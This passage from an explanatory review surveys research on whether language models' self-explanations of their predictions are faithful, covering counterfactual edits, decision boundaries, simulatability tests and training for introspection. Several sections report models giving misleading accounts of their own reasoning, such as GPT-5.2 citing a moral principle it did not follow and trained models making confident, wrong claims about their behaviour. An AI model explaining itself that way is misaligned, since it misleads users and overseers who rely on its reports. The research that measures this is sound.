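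Better models do not explain the new gap, since better self-explanations would have narrowed it. ChatGPT-5 did have the smallest gap in the study. It is quite possible that a current model's self-explanations of film reviews would again come close to LIME, this time with LIME working properly. Testing that would require repeating the comparison on film reviews with token probabilities, enough altered texts and a random baseline.

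### Cheaper ways to alter the text

Other researchers have made post-hoc methods use fewer queries without relying on self-explanations. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) distinguishes between reducing the number of features and choosing the altered texts more carefully. For example, grouping 18 words into five phrases would leave only 32 combinations to try, though the scores could not separate the words within a phrase. The paper's own method chooses each alteration based on the responses so far, so it makes fewer queries about parts of the text that seem not to matter.

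Running LIME on a small model instead of the expensive one can also cut the cost. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, tested this on all 2,210 test sentences of the film-review treebank, with 1,000 altered texts per sentence. They first compare the two models' explanations on up to 50 sentences and reject the small model if its explanations are not good enough. Otherwise, they use its explanation for every sentence that both models label the same way and run LIME on the expensive model for the rest. For GPT-4o on the film reviews, this made LIME about nine times cheaper on average with small models paid for by the token, and 14 times cheaper with the best one run on their own machine.

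They report that the substitute explanations achieve over 90 per cent of the fidelity of explanations computed on the expensive model. That figure is partly a result of the screening step, which accepts only small models that seem to reach 90 per cent. Fidelity here means how often the explanation's linear model predicts the expensive model's label for an altered text. If most altered sentences keep their original label, an explanation can score well while ranking the words badly. The result therefore supports using a small model to predict how GPT-4o will label an altered review, but it is weaker evidence that the two models rely on the same words.

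For long documents, a small model seems more useful for choosing which words to test than for replacing the target model. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a small model to narrow a legal contract from paragraphs to sentences to words, then ran LIME on GPT-4o, varying only the remaining words. Ellmer is similar, but its shortlist comes from the target model's self-explanation rather than another model's behaviour. Each explanation was scored by how far deleting its top-ranked words lowered the prediction. Ordinary LIME with 1,000 altered texts scored zero, as did the small model's own explanation with 10,000. The combined method scored 0.48, about the same as when GPT-4o did the narrowing itself. A contract can contain thousands of words, so 1,000 texts can be fewer than one per word, which gave ordinary LIME little chance of finding the important ones.

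*LIME-LLM* uses only 20 altered texts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to write each one, so some of the work moves from querying the classifier to preparing its input. Half of the texts are meant to keep the original label and half to reverse it. For an 18-word review, a linear model has to estimate 19 numbers (18 coefficients and a constant) from only 20 texts, so the result must depend heavily on which words Claude replaces and what it puts in their place.

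Picov and Goru go furthest and query the expensive model, GPT-4o mini, only once. They then mask parts of the question and measure how much this lowers the probability that Qwen-8B, a small open model, assigns to GPT-4o mini's answer. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the words this method picked out matched hand-labelled influential words better (F1 of 0.51) than those from a method that kept querying GPT-4o mini (0.37). However, agreement with hand labels measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The word scores also describe Qwen-8B, so the method could not detect whether GPT-4o mini relied on a different word to reach the same answer.

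## Whether a model knows what would change its answer

Suppose a model labels "A superb, funny film" positive and names "superb" as the most important word. The explanation may reflect the processing that led to the prediction, if some trace of it is still available when the model writes the explanation. Alternatively, the model may be producing what a person would say about the sentence, having been trained on many people's explanations of their opinions of films. Randl and colleagues lean towards the second account when they call a self-explanation the model's "guess".

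This sentence can't show which account is right because the model would name "superb" under both. A person would name the word, the classifier probably relied on it, and the explanation would do equally well on a deletion test either way. The explanations would differ when a model bases its prediction on something people would overlook, such as the rating "7/10" in the review that Ross and colleagues edited. A model with access to its own processing could name the rating, while one that imitates readers would list the praise.

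If a model's explanation contains only general knowledge, a second model that sees the same review and label should explain the prediction just as well. If the first model does better, it may have *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an observer of its behaviour lacks. Training that changes how a model decides should also change an explanation that reports its processing, but might not change one that imitates human readers.

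A model's predictions and its explanations may come from the same general sense of what makes a review positive. The explanations could then be fairly accurate even if the model has no access to how it made a particular prediction.

### Edits that flip the label

A counterfactual is a useful test because the model has to write a version of the text that it will label differently. Randl and colleagues asked three small models to do this for the snippets the models had just classified, changing as few words as possible. One snippet complained that a film only hinted at being fun and ended "Alas, these are only hints." Llama 3 changed the ending to "And indeed, these are more than just hints."

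The models also edited the titles of food recalls, which they had sorted by type of hazard:

| Model | Labels flipped, film reviews | Labels flipped, food recalls | Similarity to the original, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 39% | 11% | 0.53 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 95% | 41% | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94% | 29% | 0.85 |

The similarity score measures how many tokens the original and edited texts share in the same order, counting only edits that changed the model's prediction. Llama 3 flipped its prediction on about as many film reviews as the larger Gemma model did, while changing much less of the text.

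In the failed attempts on food recalls, the Gemma models tended to leave a word such as "salmonella" in place and put asterisks around it. Llama 3 replaced it with another hazard of the same type, such as "e. coli", so the label stayed "biological". The models had identified the important word but did not predict how they would classify the edited text. The prompt may have contributed to these failures, since it did not name a target category.

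A film review has only two possible labels, so to succeed a model needs only to write a passage with the opposite sentiment and recognize that sentiment when it reads the passage again. Someone who had never seen the model could write the same passage. The success rates of 94 and 95 per cent are therefore good evidence that the edits work, but weak evidence that the models know anything particular about themselves.

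The same problem affects the results on model size in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. The study tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and on pairs of sentences where the model judges how the second relates to the first. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. That rate can't continue indefinitely, since going from 1 to 70 billion parameters takes just over six doublings, which would add about 74 points.

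They also calculated what share of each model's changes fell within passages that people had marked as evidence. If a model changed five words and four were in marked passages, it would score 0.8. The correlation with model size was 0.78 for this score and 0.87 for the flip rate. The paper concludes that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. But larger models also write more convincing praise and classify it more reliably, and both would raise the flip rate even without any self-knowledge. Giving the same edits to another model of similar ability would help separate these explanations. If the edits flipped that model's label just as often, their success would not depend on anything specific to the model that wrote them.

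A user can at least catch a failed counterfactual by sending it back to the model. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl and colleagues sampled several candidates with more randomness and kept those that passed this check, which was 16 times faster than SHAP on average. If each attempt works with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the smallest Gemma model's success rate of 39 per cent, seven independent attempts would give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. Attempts at the same difficult review would probably fail together more often than independence implies. The procedure produces a reliable edit even from an unreliable model, because the model only has to suggest edits and the check establishes which ones flip the label.

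### The smallest edit that works

An edit that rewrites a whole review can flip the label without showing which words mattered. The smallest successful edit would be more informative, but nobody can try every rewording of a review to find it. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using tables small enough to test completely.

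In one task, a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from their age and education. The researchers collected its predictions for all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education, so they could see exactly where its answers changed. Two other tasks, on house prices and heart disease, used four features each.

For every case, the model also had to propose a change that would reverse its prediction. The researchers measured the size of a change as a fraction of each feature's range, averaged over the features. They then calculated how far a successful proposal overshot the smallest change that would have worked:

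excess distance = d(original, proposal) − d(original, smallest successful change)

In an invented example, a model predicts a low income for a 28-year-old graduate and would switch its prediction at age 35. Ages run from 17 to 96, a range of 79 years, and education stays the same. Changing the age to 35 is therefore a distance of 7/79 divided by 2, or 0.044. If the model proposes 45, the distance is 0.108 and the excess is 0.063. If it proposes 33, the prediction does not change and the explanation is false.

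When the prompt asked only for a change that would reverse the prediction, seven models succeeded 97 per cent of the time on the income task. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three tasks, but its mean excess distances were 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50. When asked to change a house so that the prediction would exceed $1.5 million, in 46 per cent of cases it chose the largest possible house, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Giving that answer requires knowing only that bigger houses cost more.

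When the prompt asked for the smallest change, the average success rate on the income task fell to 36 per cent. o3 succeeded only about 40 per cent of the time, although its successful proposals overshot by no more than 0.02 on average. This overshoot is small partly because the average excludes failures, and tiny changes work only when a case is already close to the point where the prediction switches. Across all models and tasks, 14.9 per cent of proposals were exactly the smallest change that worked, and no model exceeded 32 per cent on any task.

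Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler causes of the failures. Unstable predictions were not the main cause, since 91.4 per cent of Llama 3.3 70B's failed proposals on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic was not the main cause either, at least for o3, which always picked the closest of four houses when given the distance measure.

The researchers read 30 examples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning. The model compared possible changes carefully but never tried to predict its own answer to them, and it often referred to the classifier as some other model that it couldn't consult. When the researchers told it to predict its own answers step by step, its success rate on house prices rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent, so the problem was more than a misunderstanding of the request.

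These results fit the imitation account well, because common sense is enough to predict the direction of a change but not the point at which a particular model switches its answer. But they don't refute the other account. People may know that size matters to them in a house without knowing how many square feet would change their minds, and a model's explanations could likewise draw on information about which features it uses but not about where its thresholds are. In its word list for the Ned Kelly review, Llama 2 may similarly have included words that mattered, but too few to change its answer if they were removed.

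### Helping someone else predict the model

An explanation can be useful without naming an exact threshold. If a model's explanation for classifying a patient as healthy is mainly the patient's age, a reader can expect a different answer for someone much older. *Simulatability* is the extent to which an explanation helps an observer predict a model's behaviour. Unlike deletion tests, simulatability tests can score explanations written in ordinary prose and do not require removing words from the input.

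In 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested the simulatability of self-explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of real cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features. For each pair, a model answered one case and explained its answer, then answered the other. Five other models tried to predict the second answer, first without the explanation and then with it.

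The researchers expressed the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised accuracy from 0.75 to 0.82, for example, the gain would be 0.07 out of a possible 0.25, or 28 per cent. The gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models' answers varied from run to run. For Qwen3-32B, even an observer who always knew its most likely answer would have reached a gain of only 77.8 per cent, compared with the 35.6 per cent achieved with its explanations.

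Results varied widely around the average, from 42.8 per cent on diabetes to 6.0 per cent on the moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A person might well give that reason, but the model did not follow it. The researchers called such explanations "highly misleading" because all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading them.

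To look for privileged access, they replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better than the substitutes in every family, and the differences were statistically reliable. But the substitutes still provided 88 to 95 per cent of the gain, although their writers had no access to the model they were explaining. Most of what helped the observers was therefore available without that access.

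The rest is harder to interpret. Some models might have benefited from reading their own hidden reasoning, but the Gemma models had none and still showed the advantage. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of introspection, but it would also fit the mixed account, in which Gemma's general beliefs about heart disease shape both its predictions and its explanations, while another model's explanation would reflect slightly different beliefs.

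The benefit to observers may not extend to less tidy tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a test of five observers, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, on records of model behaviour "in the wild". Explanations from two Qwen models gave the observers no help beyond the record itself. The paper suggests that the difference in tasks may explain why this finding differs from the positive result.

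Simulatability also makes it possible to compare self-explanations with attributions, once someone has turned the attributions into sentences. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* does this for three open models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini saw a model's first answer and tried to predict its answer to another question about the same passage. These are the changes in the share of exactly correct predictions across the three models:

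| Explanation | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| Top-ranked sentence, in a fixed template | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Justification the model wrote after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Top-ranked evidence, reworded by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Top-ranked token, in a fixed template | −1.1 to +0.6 |

The justifications written after the model answered are the closest to the P-E explanations in the 2023 study. Llama 3's justifications raised accuracy by only 3.2 points, compared with 16.9 for the top-ranked sentence. Rewording the attributions made them easier to read but much less useful than the sentence in its plain template.

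The first row does not prove that models know why they answer as they do, because their reasoning can also help by containing relevant facts about the passage. In one example, the reasoning mentioned that the passage said nothing about an Office of Eastern Medicine. The next question asked when that office was founded, and GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. Llama 3's reasoning also raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy in predicting the *other* two models by 18.2 points on average, about three-quarters of the gain for predicting Llama 3 itself. As with the tables, a smaller part of the benefit was specific to the model.

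### Training a model to name the decisive word

Training ordinarily rewards models for predicting text and giving good answers, but not for correctly predicting how their answers would change if the input changed. Poor self-explanations might therefore reflect a lack of training more than a lack of access to what determines the answers.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* tests this with Tulu 2, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. The researchers used occlusion to find the word whose redaction most reduced the probability of the model's label. For the tweet "I hate waking up early", that might be "hate". They then used the word to build one of three kinds of training example, which taught the model to name the word, copy the tweet with the word redacted, or replace the word so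 that the label would change, as in "I love waking up early".

Each training run used 50,000 such examples, plus 10,000 general instructions from Tulu 2's original training, to preserve its other abilities. The label in each example was the model's own prediction, right or wrong, and training adjusted only how the model wrote the explanation that followed.

The researchers tested the models on different tweets with the self-consistency check, allowing one word per explanation. These are the shares of explanations that changed the label:

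| What the model wrote | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most important word | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| The tweet with one word redacted | 10.2% | 27.1% | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| The tweet with one word changed | 17.3% | 24.1% | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Training the models on the correct labels for the classification task instead did not have this effect. The words they named changed the label in 12.6 and 14.1 per cent of cases, almost the same as before.

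A score of 30 per cent is close to the most that any method could achieve with one word. In the training data, the word that occlusion picked changed the 7B model's label for 34.2 per cent of tweets, and the word that the untrained model picked changed it for 12.4 per cent. The comparison favours occlusion because it in effect runs the test in advance to pick its word.

The 34.2 per cent is therefore better treated as a ceiling than as a competing score. Before training, the 7B model reached about 36 per cent of that ceiling. Its 30.0 per cent after training would be 88 per cent of it, although the tweets were different and training may have changed the ceiling. The model had learned to predict, from reading a tweet once, most of what occlusion finds by redacting each word separately.

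Training also improved kinds of explanation that the models had not practised. On tweets, the 13B model trained only to name words became better at redacting them and at writing counterfactuals. When the prompt allowed any number of words, the 7B model's lists changed the label in 45.1 per cent of cases, up from 21.6. Training the 13B model on tweets also raised its word-naming score by 7.2 points for judging pairs of sentences and 4.4 points for sorting news by topic. Gains in the other two kinds of explanation did not transfer reliably between tasks.

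Some scores fell after training. When the 7B model was trained on news topics, the words it named changed the label in 19.9 per cent of cases, down from 24.8 per cent. The training also changed the classifiers. The 7B model's accuracy on news topics fell from 75 per cent to as low as 53 per cent, depending on the kind of explanation it had learned, although the paper reports no significant drop in accuracy. The training examples describe what influenced the original model's predictions, so a model that has changed this much may have learned to explain those predictions rather than its own.

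*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained on a fixed set of explanations described their own changed behaviour better than they reproduced the old behaviour in the training examples. Imitating the examples would not produce that pattern. If this also holds for tweets, the new explanations could match the new classifier even though nobody updated the examples.

We can't tell from the words in Tulu 2's successful explanations which account is right. On tweets, the most common words included "not", "no", "hate" and "love", and on news topics they included "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks". The researchers take this difference as a sign that the model had learned more than a fixed trick. But a careful reader might choose the same words, and training could have taught the model a better general rule, such as paying more attention to negations. To test for privileged access, the researchers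 would have needed to train a second model on the same examples and see whether it could name Tulu 2's decisive words equally well.

Models can also be trained to explain themselves without using occlusion. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes rewarding a model when an observer can use its reasoning to predict its answer to a related input. The reward comes from observed behaviour, so the method needs no list of correct explanations. But any such training needs to be checked with a variety of observers. In *Would this change your answer?*, trained explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the models had learned to make confident, specific claims about their behaviour that were often wrong.

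### Rules that common sense cannot supply

A stronger test gives a model a decision rule that nobody could guess and then asks about it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make, and gave each character random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat and might prefer low ceilings as easily as high ones. He always took the option with the higher total

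Σ wᵢ · oᵢ

where wᵢ is his weight for attribute i and oᵢ is the option's value on it.

The models were trained on 50 choices by each character but never saw the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were using. In separate chats, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not seen the choices, it was 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats can't explain the result.

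Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlation for 100 new characters whose preferences were left to the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. Common sense could contribute to this last result, since a model's assumptions about what a character would like may guide both its choices and its reports, so the results with random weights are better evidence.

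Plunkett and colleagues show that a model can describe a rule it has learned only by example, which the imitation account does not allow. They do not claim that the models introspected. The training that taught the models to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have taught them to say that Macbeth likes low ceilings. A correct report produced this way would still be useful to someone who wanted to know the rule.

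The missing comparison with a second model appears in work by Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with an added line such as "Hint: B", and recorded whether its answer changed when they removed the hint. This is occlusion applied to one line of the prompt. They then trained a copy of Qwen and a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether Qwen's answer would change and what it would become:

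| Model making the prediction | Both parts correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

Untrained Qwen almost always predicted that the hint made no difference, though the researchers had balanced the questions so that it mattered about half the time. If Qwen had any access to its own processing, it did not use that access without training. After training on the same kind of data, it led Llama by 25 points, much more than the advantage of self-explanations in the simulatability tests.

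Part of that lead may come from access to Qwen's answers rather than its reasons. The trained copy can predict what Qwen would say without the hint by answering the question itself, since its answer will usually be the same. Llama has to learn where Qwen's knowledge differs from its own. Answering the question itself helps the copy predict Qwen's behaviour, but it is closer to rerunning the experiment than to observing how Qwen reached its decision.

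Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the advantage depends on how similar the explaining model is to the model being explained. They trained several models to describe what kinds of text activate particular patterns inside Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 for descriptions of its own patterns, its predecessor Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. A closely related model could therefore do as well as the model itself, at least when the researchers supplied the internal pattern as input.

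*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such results follow from how the models are built. A model already works with its own internal representations, while another model must first learn to translate them. On this view, the advantage is real but gives no reason to think the model has a separate process for examining itself. For someone who wants a faithful explanation, the cause of the advantage matters less than whether it appears on the task at hand.

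A model often doesn't know what would change its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on records of that behaviour. It also describes an experiment on grammar, in which models' judgements of sentences matched their own probabilities no better than those of other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a result in which models judged the randomness setting used for their own text no better than the setting used for other models' text. It concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

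Film reviews are a poor test of whether a model has special knowledge of what drives its own answers, because a second model can already identify the words that usually make a review positive. A fairer test would use Plunkett and colleagues' design and train a classifier to give randomly chosen weights to ordinary features of a review, such as its length or whether it mentions the director. If the classifier then named those features and an outside model given the same reviews and labels did not, general knowledge of film criticism could not explain the difference.
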